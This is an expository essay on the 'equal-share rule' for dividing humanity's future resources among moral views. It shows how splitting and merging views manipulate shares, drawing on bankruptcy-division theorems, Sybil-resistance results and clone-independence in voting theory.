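# Counting moral views when each view gets an equal share of the future

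## The equal-share rule and why it needs a count of views

The equal-share rule divides resources among people who disagree about what is good or right. If there are n distinct moral views, each receives 1/n of the resources, however many people hold it, and those people use that portion according to their view. A moral view here means a set of values about what is good or right, and therefore about how people should use resources. Examples include utilitarianism and the conviction that wild places should stay wild.

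The equal-share rule divides the future by the number of moral views, so it requires a count, and views are hard to count. Religions have denominations, schools of philosophy have factions, and two people who agree about nearly everything in daily life may want very different things done with a galaxy. Few authors have written about the equal-share rule itself. Most work relevant to the counting problem comes from related subjects, such as voting theory, bargaining theory and the study of how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct.

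### Dividing the far future

The rule could apply to a charity's budget, but people who write about dividing resources between values mostly have in mind all the resources that humanity and its descendants might one day reach in space. Almost all the resources that anyone can ever use lie outside the solar system. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* says that choices about who owns them "are decisions about almost everything that will ever happen". Forethought is a research organisation that studies the period after artificial general intelligence (AGI), when its writers expect people to be vastly richer and space settlement to become practical.

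In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether people with that much power would agree on what to do with it, and they doubt it. Much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure makes a life good, and someone who thinks satisfying preferences does can both vote for better hospitals. But as each gains the technology to build the best life their theory allows, the two lives look less and less alike. The hedonist's might end up as uniform bliss with hardly any preferences.

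Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. Suppose most people hold common-sense views and would be content with a very good version of familiar human life, while a small group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach, giving each group a future close to the best it can imagine. The deal works because the majority is satisfied with one galaxy and the utilitarians don't mind where theirs are. Differences in patience or in attitudes to risk can support deals too. The same resources can sometimes serve two views at once, as when people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom agree to create beings who have both. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that they mostly picture this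 bargaining happening before widespread settlement, so the parties would be trading claims on places nobody has reached.

The starting division of resources would hardly matter if trade always went this well. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade goes badly for views that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good, however much the adherents already have. If two such views also give the far future full weight, and each has its own specific best use for matter and energy, their adherents have little to offer one another. Without a useful trade, people with a linear view and a quarter of the resources get a quarter of the value they would get from all of them. People whose view is easy to satisfy might get nearly everything they want from a hundredth of the resources. The starting division therefore matters most to people with linear views.

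The Forethought essay gives no rule for what anyone is entitled to in that opening division. Moorhouse and MacAskill do warn about how a division might go wrong. They observe that the result of bargaining depends heavily on how much power each party has and on what happens if the talks fail, and they worry that a majority could ban things that only a minority values.

The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a more specific outcome, in which resources are divided between two clusters of values. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, get the resources near Earth in space and time. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, get the distant galaxies and the far future. The essay estimates that mundane values could be 99% fulfilled with 1% of the cosmos, leaving 99% for exotic values, and gives this arrangement roughly a 5% chance of coming about.

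The future could be divided through a market, a war, a negotiation, an autocrat with mixed values, or a single AI that carries out what humanity would want after idealised reflection (coherent extrapolated volition). The writer expects some mixture of these and doesn't choose between them, reasoning that each would tend to send resources to whoever cares about them most.

That conclusion also requires the two clusters to have comparable influence when the division takes place. In the essay's worked example, each cluster begins with half of everything and values its favourite kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other kind. On the writer's scale, each side's half is worth 50.5 to it, which rises to 100 once they trade so that each has all of its favourite kind. This starting point is in effect the equal-share rule with n = 2, and n is 2 because the writer found two clusters convenient.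 Someone who listed the exotic values separately would have started from a different equal division, even though the people and the galaxies were the same.

### Four bases for a share

From here on, a view's share means the fraction of the resources set aside for it at the start, before any trade. The equal-share rule gives every view the same share. The headcount rule gives each view a share proportional to the number of people who hold it, its adherents. A credence rule gives each view a share proportional to its credence, the probability that some person or group assigns to its being correct. Division by existing power leaves each view with whatever its adherents already own or can take and defend.

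When people discuss how to divide space, they argue most about using existing power as the basis. *On Owning Galaxies* attacks the expectation that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies; its writer thinks that people who expect property rights to survive such an upheaval lack imagination. The question has also reached policy scenarios such as *AI 2040*, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes a carefully managed transition to advanced AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the group moved its discussion of which auction should decide "who gets how many galaxies" out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington.

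*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a reply from July 2026, disputes the result. In the scenario, everyone receives claims on space and may sell them. The writer compares this with the privatisation of Soviet industry, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. The writer proposes giving each person a share that nobody may sell or use as collateral. If people devote these shares to what their own views recommend, the outcome is the headcount rule. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* starts with a similar society, in which a million people each own a distant galaxy and must decide what to do with it.

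The headcount rule also requires counting, but of persons. One reader of the July reply objected that people could get around any per-person scheme by cloning themselves. The writer answered that a person's clones might count as part of the same entity. That is a decision about where one claimant ends and the next begins, and the equal-share rule needs the same kind of decision about views. For now, persons are much easier to count than views, because births and deaths are recorded and no similar record separates one moral view from another.

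None of the four bases has won general acceptance. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) says it remains "very open" what mix of democracy, markets and AI advice should govern the use of space resources.

Strict egalitarians hold that everyone should have the same level of material goods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains that they most commonly appeal to the equal respect people are due. Supporters of the equal-share rule extend this idea to moral views. The members of a small faith may be as serious about it as the members of a large one, and a faith's size owes a good deal to birth rates and old wars, which are poor evidence that its teaching is correct. Supporters also want to protect small views. Under headcount, a linear view with few adherents loses nearly everything it could have had unless trade makes up the loss,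 while a fixed share guarantees it a minimum. Whether respect for persons carries over to views is disputed.

### Views, adherents and organisations

Individuation means deciding where one view ends and another begins, and so how many views there are. Splitting happens when people present what had counted as one view as several, and merging happens when they present several views as one. Either can be sincere, since believers do fall out over doctrine and old opponents sometimes discover that they agree. Either can also be tactical, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is.

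A view usually comes with a group of people who hold it, and often with an organisation that speaks for them, so it is easy to count the group or the organisation instead of the view. The history of the Mormon Church, which Moorhouse and MacAskill use for another purpose in the Forethought essay, shows the difference. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Church in the nineteenth century. The US government pressed hard for its abolition, and in 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. The organisation survived the change and kept nearly all of its members, but its teaching on marriage was different. Suppose the Church had been holding a share in trust for its view in 1889. A member who still believed in plural marriage in 1891 could reasonably complain that the Church had kept the share after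 abandoning part of the view it was meant for.

People don't each hold one fixed view either. They convert, and they are often torn between views. *Stratified Utopia* claims, plausibly, that each person has several sets of values, to different degrees and in different contexts. If so, even "the number of adherents" is a simplification, since someone who is half a utilitarian and half a loyal parent has to be counted under one view or divided between the two.

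Two people can both accept classical utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, and still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that accepting the same doctrine is nowhere near enough for two such people to agree on what an excellent future looks like. Though both are classical utilitarians, they might have incompatible plans for how to use a galaxy.

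The same essay gives an even more awkward case. Annie and Bob both think that worship is what matters, but they worship different deities. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. By any ordinary description, Annie's view is closer to Bob's than to Claudia's. Yet Annie and Bob will probably each find it easier to bargain with Claudia than with each other, because both accept that no single act can worship two deities. Somebody who counts views by subject matter gets two, worship and environment, while somebody who counts by what each person wants done gets three. Under the equal-share rule, Claudia's view gets half of the future on the first count and a third on the second, even though her view is the same in both.

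### A thousand people and four views

An invented population of 1,000 people makes the rules easier to compare. Each person holds exactly one view, which is a simplification.

Six hundred belong to a religious tradition and hold that people should live and use what they have in the service of God, as the tradition teaches. Two hundred are Kantians, who hold that one must never treat a person merely as a means and would use resources to secure the conditions in which people can direct their own lives. One hundred are total utilitarians, who would fill the available space with as much wellbeing as it can support. The last hundred believe that wild nature has value in itself and would leave as much of the universe alone as they could.

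| View | Adherents | Equal-share rule | Headcount rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious tradition | 600 | 25% | 60% |
| Kantian | 200 | 25% | 20% |
| Total utilitarian | 100 | 25% | 10% |
| Wild nature | 100 | 25% | 10% |

Under equal shares, the religious tradition gets 35 percentage points less than under headcount, the Kantians get 5 more, and the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature get 15 more each. Headcount sets aside 0.1% of the resources for each individual's view. Equal shares set aside about 0.04% per religious believer and 0.25% per utilitarian, six times as much, because the tradition has six times as many members. A believer who accepts equal shares has to accept that the utilitarians' view counts for as much as the tradition's, even though far fewer people hold it.

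The believer may instead accept the principle of equal shares but object to how the views are counted. The 600 believers share a scripture and a founder, but some think that the others' form of worship is close to idolatry. Some read the scripture as a command to settle the heavens, and others as a command to stay and tend the Earth. The tradition's leaders call these disagreements within one family. A few congregations say that they have had a separate faith for centuries and that no outsider has ever asked them about it. The Kantians would prefer the leaders to be right, because their 25% share depends on there being only four views in total. It is unclear whether the religious tradition is one view or several, and who could decide.

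## What splitting and merging do to the shares

Suppose the tradition's leaders stop insisting that they head one family, and its three sects, with 200 members each, register as separate views. The list grows from four views to six, and each view receives a sixth of the resources. Together the three sects now receive half, up from the quarter the tradition received before, even though it still has 600 members and their beliefs haven't changed.

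The same thing happens with other numbers. If the adherents of one of n views present it as k views, k entries replace one and the list grows to n + k − 1. The group's combined share goes from 1/n to

k / (n + k − 1).

The gain is (k − 1)(n − 1) / [n(n + k − 1)], which is positive whenever k is at least 2 and there is at least one other view on the list. The gain grows with k, and the group's total share approaches 100% as it splits into more views. Each of the other views drops from 1/n to 1/(n + k − 1). In the example, the Kantians, the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature each fall from 25% to 16.7%, though they had no part in the tradition's split.

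Splitting increases a group's share by a larger proportion when the list of views is longer. If there are two views and one group splits in two, its share rises from a half to two thirds. If there are a hundred views, its share rises from 1% to 2/101, which is nearly double. So a list that separates views by small differences, which might seem the most respectful way to treat those differences, also gives people the strongest reason to invent more of them.

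The sects gain from splitting even if they aren't colluding. Suppose each regards the other two as idolaters and would never share resources with them. If they had previously divided the tradition's 25% evenly, each sect controlled 8.3% of the resources before the split and controls 16.7% after it. A sincere schism increases their shares as much as a staged one, so the increase is not evidence of bad faith.

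Merging runs the other way. If the adherents of m views present them as one, the list shrinks to n − m + 1 and their combined share goes from m/n to

1 / (n − m + 1).

When the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature merge, their joint share falls from 50% to 33.3%, and the tradition and the Kantians each rise from 25% to 33.3%. A merger always reduces its members' joint share unless it includes every view on the list, in which case the joint share stays at 100%.

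This is an awkward result for a rule meant to govern a very long future, in which people might come to agree through argument. Two groups that discover they want the same thing get a smaller combined share if they admit it. They do better to stay registered as separate views and cooperate in private, so the number of registered views would tend to rise with new disagreements but not fall when they are resolved.

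### The race to split

Other groups can also split. If the Kantians respond to the three sects by dividing into three schools, the list has eight views. The tradition and the Kantians then get 37.5% each, and the tradition's best response is to found more sects.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) analyse this kind of race as a game in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*. ("Sybil" is computer scientists' term for a false identity.) In their simplest example, participants divide a prize R in proportion to the number of identities each presents. Someone with x identities, facing y identities from everyone else, receives Rx/(x + y). That amount rises with every identity added, so there is no best number to present. The game also has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no participant would want to deviate from alone.

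Charging a fee for each identity limits how far groups split, but the outcome may still be bad. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give an example with a prize of 10, a fee of 0.1 and three rival identities. A group with one identity earns 2.4 after the fee, and a group with two earns 3.8. If we extend their calculation, the best reply is 14 identities, which earn about 6.8. If four groups all reason this way, they can settle at 19 identities each. Each group then gets a quarter of the prize, as it would if nobody had split, but together they have spent 7.6 of the 10 on fees, which leaves each group with 0.6.

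A high enough fee for each extra identity would prevent the race to split. With four groups and a prize of 10, a group that adds a second identity gains 1.5, so the fee would have to be at least 15% of the prize. When the prize is everything humanity can reach, nobody could pay that in advance. Smaller burdens, such as writing a creed or training clergy, would hardly slow anyone down.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also describe a method without a fee, which they call "pie shrinking with crowding". The organisers hand out less in total as more claimants appear. The total has to shrink steeply to remove the gain from splitting. Let f(n) be what each identity gets when there are n of them. A claimant who adds one identity gets 2f(n + 1) instead of f(n), and gains nothing only if f(n + 1) is at most half of f(n). If a lone claimant gets the whole prize, f(n) can therefore be at most 1/2^(n−1).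 Even at that limit, four views would get an eighth each, with half of the future going to nobody, and ten views would get about 2% between them. The method also assumes that people care only about what they receive. The friends of wild nature want most of the universe left alone, so they would have a reason to register extra views to keep more of it idle.

A more obvious safeguard is a minimum size. Suppose any 100 people may register a view and nobody may sign up for more than one. The tradition has enough people for six views, the Kantians for two, and the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature for one each. If every group registers as many as it can, the list has ten views, and the original groups end up with 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. This is the same as dividing the future by headcount, because each group gets one share for every 100 members.

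Other minimums give similar results. At 50 people, the groups register 12, 4, 2 and 2 views, so the shares again match headcount. At 70, they register 8, 2, 1 and 1, and the tradition gets slightly more than its share by headcount because the smaller groups have more people left over. A very high minimum doesn't help. It would have to exceed 300 people to stop the tradition from registering twice, and then none of the other three views could register.

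A minimum size leaves every group with exactly one registered view only if the smallest group can meet it and the largest can't meet it twice, so the largest group must have fewer than twice as many adherents as the smallest. When groups are that close in size, equal shares and headcount give similar results anyway. The choice between the two rules matters most when group sizes differ widely, and in those cases a minimum size turns the equal-share rule into headcount unless somebody also checks that the registered views really differ.

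### When merging pays

The minimum also creates the first exception to the rule that merging is a mistake. If the minimum is 200 people, the tradition can register three views and the Kantians one, which gives them 75% and 25%, while the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature get nothing. If those two groups merge, they have 200 people and one view out of five, or 20%. They may want opposite things done with a galaxy, but they can agree to split the 20% evenly, which gives each group the 10% it would have received by headcount.

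Political parties do this regularly. Many electoral systems give no seats to a party below some percentage of the vote, and Electowiki's *D'Hondt method* notes that small parties often form coalitions before an election to reach that threshold. Some countries respond by setting a separate threshold for joint lists.

Rounding can let views gain by merging even where there is no threshold. Parliaments have to round because nobody can hold 2.6 seats, and the same problem would arise in dividing whole galaxies or council places among views. Peters (2025) explains the main methods in *COMSOC Lecture 4*, a lecture on the mathematics of collective choice. Thomas Jefferson proposed picking a number of people per seat, such as 30,000, dividing each state's population by it and rounding down. The same calculation applies to registering views under a minimum size. The modern version fixes the number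 of seats and adjusts the divisor until the rounded numbers add up to it. Austria uses this version, under the name D'Hondt, to give seats to parties. Adams's method is the same except that it rounds up.

Rounding down drops each party's remainder, so two parties can gain a seat by merging if their remainders add up to at least one seat. Rounding up turns each party's partial seat into a whole one, so a party that splits can be rounded up twice.

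Suppose five indivisible units are divided among the four views by headcount. Under Jefferson's method, a divisor of 150 gives the tradition four units, the Kantians one, and the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature none. If the last two merge into a group of 200, the same divisor would result in six units, so it has to rise a little, to 160 for example, to keep the total at five. The tradition then gets three units, the Kantians one and the merged group one. Under Adams's method, the two small views do better by staying separate. They then get one unit each and the tradition gets two, whereas if they merge, they get one unit between them and the tradition gets three.

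*Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* (Balinski and Young, 1977) says that a method encourages coalitions if a merged party never gets fewer seats than its parts would have won separately, and encourages schisms if a merged party never gets more. Among divisor methods, a family that includes Jefferson's and Adams's, Jefferson's is the only one that encourages coalitions and guarantees each party at least its exact proportional number of seats, rounded down. Adams's is the only one that encourages schisms and never gives a party more than its exact number, rounded up. In one of the paper's examples, six parties compete for 36 seats under Jefferson's method. Two of them, with 14,614 and 9,225 votes out of 100,000, win eight seats in total if they run separately and nine if they merge.

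Balinski and Young thought a legislature should usually encourage coalitions for the sake of political stability. Encouraging them seems less desirable when the parties are moral views. Supporters of equal shares want to protect small views, and a method that pushes people who value wild nature into a joint list with utilitarians protects their view poorly.

Balinski and Young call an apportionment method stable if merging two parties changes their combined total by no more than one seat, and they showed that several well-known methods, including Jefferson's and Adams's, are stable. A change of one unit is small when there are a million galaxies to divide, though it is large when there are only five units. The equal-share rule doesn't limit the change this way, since a group can go from a quarter of the resources to nearly all of them by splitting.

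### Rules for dividing too little among too many

Economists have studied splitting and merging most thoroughly in the case of a bankrupt firm. The creditors' claims add up to more than the firm's remaining money, called the estate, and a rule determines how much each creditor gets. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, credits Barry O'Neill with starting the formal study of such problems, though rabbis and philosophers had proposed answers many centuries earlier.

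To carry the idea over to moral views, let every adherent claim one unit of resources on behalf of their view, and suppose there are only 400 units. The four views then have claims of 600, 200, 100 and 100. Thomson's survey describes several rules that could settle the matter:

- **Proportional rule:** each claimant gets the same fraction of their claim.
- **Constrained equal awards:** each gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed.
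- **Constrained equal losses:** each falls short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody goes below zero.
- **Talmudic rule:** if the estate is no more than half of the total claims, each gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim. If the estate is larger, the rule equalises losses in a similar way.

| Rule | Religious tradition | Kantian | Total utilitarian | Wild nature | Tradition's total as three sects |
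|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Talmudic | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 225 |
| Proportional | 240 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 240 |
| Constrained equal losses | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

With these numbers, constrained equal awards gives the same result as the equal-share rule, so the tradition again doubles its total by splitting. The proportional rule divides the units by headcount, so splitting changes nothing. Under constrained equal losses, the tradition would lose by splitting. The other three views get nothing separately, but they would get 100 units if they merged into a single claimant with 400 adherents.

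Under the Talmudic rule, creditors can sometimes gain by splitting their claims and sometimes by merging them. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, gives an example with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400 and an estate of 400. The awards are 50, 100, 125 and 125. The creditor who is owed 400 gets no more than the one who is owed 300, so the last 100 of her claim adds nothing to her award. If she divides her claim into two claims of 200, each receives 87.5 and her total rises from 125 to 175. If the estate is 700 instead, the creditors who are owed 100 and 200 receive about 167 between them, but they receive 200 if they merge their claims. To choose between splitting and merging, creditors only need to know whether the estate is below or above half of the total claims.

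Sometimes only one of the two moves is possible. De Frutos points out that a married couple may be able to file a joint tax return, but a single taxpayer can't file as two people. A bank, however, can easily pass parts of its claim to subsidiaries. She therefore studied merging and splitting separately, for rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally and give consistent answers when some claimants take their awards and leave. Roughly, claimants can't gain by merging under such a rule if each extra unit of claim brings in no more than the one before, and can't gain by splitting if it brings in no less. Ju (2003), in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, reached similar results for moves that involve only two claimants.

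For moral views, splitting is the main concern, since a large church can found new congregations at will. But the rules in this family that resist splitting are the ones that give large claims at least as much as headcount does. Constrained equal losses, an extreme case, gives the smaller views in the table nothing.

### Why only the proportional rule resists both moves

De Frutos proved that the proportional rule is the only one that resists both splitting and merging. She assumes only that a rule gives away the whole estate and gives nobody a negative amount. The equal-share rule meets both conditions, so her theorem applies to it.

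The proof starts with a rule under which creditors can never gain by merging or splitting. Under such a rule, merging a group of creditors can't change the group's total award. If the total rose, they would gain by merging, and if it fell, a single creditor with the merged claim would gain by splitting. So if all the creditors except one merge, the merged creditor receives what its members received before. Since the estate hasn't changed, the remaining creditor also receives what she received before. Her award can therefore depend on her own claim, the sum of all claims and the size of the estate, but not on how the other claims are distributed.

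De Frutos then shows that equal claims must get equal awards. Suppose creditors A and B have the same claim but A gets more. If everyone except A merges into one block, A's award stays the same. If instead everyone except B merges, B's award stays the same. Now suppose A splits her claim in the first case into two halves, held under the names A and B, and B does the same in the second. Both cases now have an identical list of two half-claims and one block, but the halves must add up to A's larger award in the first case and B's smaller award in the second. The same list can't produce two different totals, so A and B must have received the same amount.

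The rest of the argument cuts claims into equal pieces. The tradition has 600 of the 1,000 claims. If everyone's claims are cut into ten equal blocks of 100, each block gets a tenth of the estate. Cutting and rejoining claims can't change a group's total, so the tradition, with six blocks, must get six tenths. This works for any claim whose share of the total is a ratio of whole numbers, which covers every case in which claims are counted in whole numbers. For other claims, such as a probability of 1/√2, de Frutos places the claim between two fractions that are very close together. Under such a rule, a larger claim never gets less than a smaller one, so the award must lie between the awards for those two fractions. As the fractions get closer to the claim, the only award that remains possible is the proportional one.

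When a view needed at least 100 people to count, groups again raced to split. Each group divided into blocks of 100 and every block got an equal share, so each group's total share was roughly proportional to its headcount.

O'Neill (1980), in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, had already proved a weaker form of the result. He singled out the proportional rule, but he also required that equal claims get equal treatment, that awards not jump at every point as claims change, and that adding a claimant with a claim of zero not change the others' awards. Youngsub Chun showed that the last requirement was unnecessary, and de Frutos removed the other two. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, found that ruling out moves by two claimants at a time is enough. This makes the theorem harder to avoid, because two groups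 can collude far more easily than twenty.

Computer scientists proved a similar theorem while studying Bitcoin. Miners, the people who run computers to maintain Bitcoin's records, compete for a reward, and a miner can pose as several miners or join a pool with others. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved that rewarding miners in proportion to their computing power is the only rule that pays out the whole reward, disregards miners' names and lets no one gain by splitting or pooling, provided miners care only about their average reward.

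Chen and colleagues also describe two rules that fail. The first, a compromise between equal shares and headcount, makes shares proportional to the square root of the number of adherents. The tradition then gets about 42% of the resources as one view and about 55% as three sects. The second makes shares proportional to the square of the number. The utilitarians and the friends of wild nature then get under 5% between them as separate views and about 9% if they merge. The equal-share rule follows the same pattern, with the number of adherents raised to the power of zero. Any power below one rewards splitting and any power above one rewards merging, so a compromise between equal shares and headcount reduces the gain from splitting but doesn't eliminate it.

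### Equal division with a fixed list

Equal division does much better when nobody can add to the list or remove anything from it. Ju and colleagues call a rule reallocation-proof if no group of claimants can change the group's total by passing claims among themselves, with the same claimants present before and after. Equal division has this property because the shares don't depend on the size of anyone's claim.

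Ju and colleagues showed that, apart from some mathematical oddities, every reallocation-proof rule for three or more claimants gives each claimant the sum of two parts. The first is a fixed amount, which may depend on who the claimants are but not on what they claim. The second is proportional to the claimant's claim. Equal division has only the fixed part, and the proportional rule has only the proportional part.

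They then let the list vary and found that a rule must meet two further conditions to resist merging and splitting: a claimant with a claim of zero must get nothing, and removing such a claimant must leave everyone else's award unchanged. Equal division breaks both. If a fifth view with no adherents is added to the four in the example, it receives 20% of the resources, and every other view drops from 25% to 20%. Equal division gives a share to each place on the list, so a view can gain shares by splitting.

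Even with a fixed list, capping each view's share at what it asks for can make manipulation possible again. The reason for a cap is that there is no point in giving a galaxy to people who need only a planet, and the resulting rule is constrained equal awards again. Ju and colleagues give an example with claims of 1, 3 and 3 and an estate of 6, where the awards are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second claimant transfers one unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, everyone gets 2, and the first two claimants' joint total rises from 3.5 to 4. Similarly, people whose moral views are easily satisfied could exaggerate their needs on behalf of friends whose views are not.

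### What the theorems leave open

De Frutos's theorem rules out equal shares only if people can change the list and the rule depends only on names and sizes. We can drop either condition to avoid this result.

The list could be closed on a particular date, preferably one that has passed before anyone knows that places on it will be valuable. If the tradition broke up afterwards, its sects would divide its 25% among themselves, and two views that merged would keep both of their shares. Nobody would gain by relabelling a group. But the organisers would need to count the views correctly once, and any mistake would be permanent. A moral view that somebody first thought of a century later would get nothing unless an existing group adopted it.

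A closed list also keeps each view's share the same size, but it doesn't stop newcomers from changing how that share is used. If adherents decide by majority vote how to use their view's share, 150 religious believers could declare themselves utilitarians, outvote the 100 existing ones and gain control of the utilitarian quarter of the future. Their religious tradition would still keep its own quarter, because the shares are equal however many adherents each view has.

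Alternatively, shares could follow a total that stays the same when people split or merge. The number of adherents is one such total, but dividing by it gives up equal standing for views altogether. Credence is another. If someone gives a doctrine a 30% chance of being correct and then learns that it comes in three versions, the probabilities of the versions should still add up to 30%. Inherited shares on a closed list work the same way, with the original quarter as the total that people pass on. Bargaining over resources without a formula is not automatically neutral between splitting and merging, because groups that negotiate as one party can end up with less than they would have got separately.

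The remaining option is a rule that accounts for how similar the views are, so that three sects with nearly identical plans for a galaxy together receive little more than one would.

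## The clone problem in voting and how far it carries over

Voting theorists have studied duplicates for decades, because a candidate who closely resembles another can change who wins an election. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, begins with his election as class treasurer at the age of twelve. His opponent was a girl named Michelle, and after a quick calculation he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If each girl's voters had the other girl as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

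Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, with no outsider between two of them or level with any of them. Voters can still disagree about which clone is best and about whether the set belongs at the top or the bottom.

A voting rule is independent of clones if taking one clone off the ballot doesn't change whether a clone wins or, when none does, which other candidate wins.

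Plurality voting, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, fails this test. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. If two clones replace A, and each is the favourite of 30 of the 60, B wins with 40 votes even though those 60 voters prefer both clones to B.

The Borda count fails in the opposite direction, because a clone can help the option it copies. An option gets one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, so with only A and B on the ballot, A wins by 60 to 40. If C, a clone that everyone ranks just below B, joins the ballot, the 60 voters rank the options A, B, C and the 40 rank them B, C, A. A then gets two points from each of the 60, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, for a total of 140. B wins, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

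Clones therefore hurt their own side under plurality and can help it under the Borda count. The equal-share rule is like the Borda count because a group gains by adding entries to the list. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that some standard ways of training chatbots on people's preferences implicitly use the Borda count, even though many of the answers people compare are nearly the same.

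### How some rules resist clones

Tideman examined 13 existing voting rules and found only two that were independent of clones in sets of any size. One was the alternative vote, now often called instant runoff. Voters rank the candidates, and the candidate with the fewest first places drops out. Each of that candidate's ballots passes to the voter's next choice, and the process repeats. When a clone drops out, its votes go to another clone as long as one remains. The last clone left therefore has the votes it would have had if the other clones had not run.

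Instant runoff has other faults. It can drop a candidate who would beat every rival head to head, and moving a candidate up on some ballots can make that candidate lose. Tideman devised ranked pairs to avoid these faults. He illustrates it with an example of 27 voters. Fifteen voters rank W, X and Y above Z, in various orders, and the other twelve put Z first. W, X and Y are clones, and each beats Z by three votes. Among the clones, W beats X by nine votes, X beats Y by 13, and Y beats W by five, so they form a cycle.

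An older rule, minimax, picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. It elects Z, who loses to every other candidate but never by more than three votes, because every clone loses to another clone by at least five. If W withdraws, X has no defeats left and wins instead, so minimax isn't independent of clones.

Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. It places X above Y, then W above X. It skips Y's win over W because accepting it would create a cycle. It then places all three clones above Z, so W wins.

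Ranked pairs resists clones because each clone has the same margin against any given outsider. Adding a clone repeats results already on the list and adds contests between clones, which affect the order within the set but not the set's position. Ties complicate this, so *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) adds a tie-breaking procedure that makes the rule fully independent of clones. Markus Schulze's rule is also independent of clones. It compares two candidates by the strongest chain of head-to-head wins leading from each to the other, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. It also elects W in Tideman's example.

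A simpler remedy would be to remove all but one candidate from each set of clones and then apply any voting rule. Tideman rejected this because the result could change abruptly when a set of candidates barely stopped being clones. Organisers who merged identical views before dividing the future equally would face the same problem. A single point of doctrine could decide whether they counted the three sects as one view or three, and counting them as three would double the sects' joint share.

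### Choosing among the clones

Independence of clones requires only that some clone wins when one should. Composition consistency, which Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier studied in the 1990s, also governs which clone should win, as *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure 2026) explains. Under composition consistency, the result must match that of a two-stage election, in which voters first choose between clone sets, treating each as one candidate, and then use the same rule to choose within the winning set.

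Instant runoff fails this test. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer both A1 and A2 to B. Of these, 31 put A1 first and 29 put A2 first. The other 40 rank B first, A2 second and A1 third. A2 has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, and A1 then beats B by 60 to 40. A clone has won, as it should, but A2 would have beaten A1 by 69 to 31 in a contest between the two clones. Ranked pairs elects A2.

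Dividing resources raises the same two questions. Organisers could keep the religious tradition's total at 25% and still divide it unfairly among its sects. Composition consistency suggests using the same rule inside the tradition as outside it, which gives each of the three sects 8.3%. If one sect later split in two, its halves would get about 4.2% each and no other view's share would change. This works only if the organisers already know which views are branches of which.

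### Near-clones in real elections

Exact clones are very rare when there are many voters, because a single unusual ballot can separate them. Delemazure uses two measures of how close a pair of candidates is to being exact clones. The first is the share of voters who would have to be left out to make them so. The second is the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates needed per ballot to put the pair next to each other.

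The two measures can order pairs of candidates differently. In one of Delemazure's examples, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine voters put one pair side by side, and the tenth puts the other 98 candidates between them. For this pair, the first measure is only 10%, but the second is 9.8 swaps per voter. Another pair has one candidate between them on four ballots and none on the other six, so the first measure is 40% and the second is only 0.4 swaps per voter.

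Delemazure proved that no rule can be fully independent of near-clones if it follows the majority whenever there are two candidates. Suppose 50 voters rank A first, B second and C third, 50 rank them in the reverse order, and one ranks A first, C second and B third. B and C are exact clones, and only one of the 101 voters ranks another candidate between A and B.

- If A wins, removing A should make its near-clone B win, but C beats B by 51 to 50.
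- If B wins, removing B should make its clone C win, but A beats C by 51 to 50.
- If C wins, removing C should make B win, but A beats B by 51 to 50.

More voters can make the near-clones as close as we like without changing the argument.

A weaker requirement is that at least one of the two near-clones can drop out without changing the result, except perhaps which of the two wins. With three candidates and no tie for first place, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always meet this requirement, and instant runoff meets it when at most a third of voters rank the third candidate between the near-clones. With four or more candidates, all three rules can fail it, however close the near-clones are.

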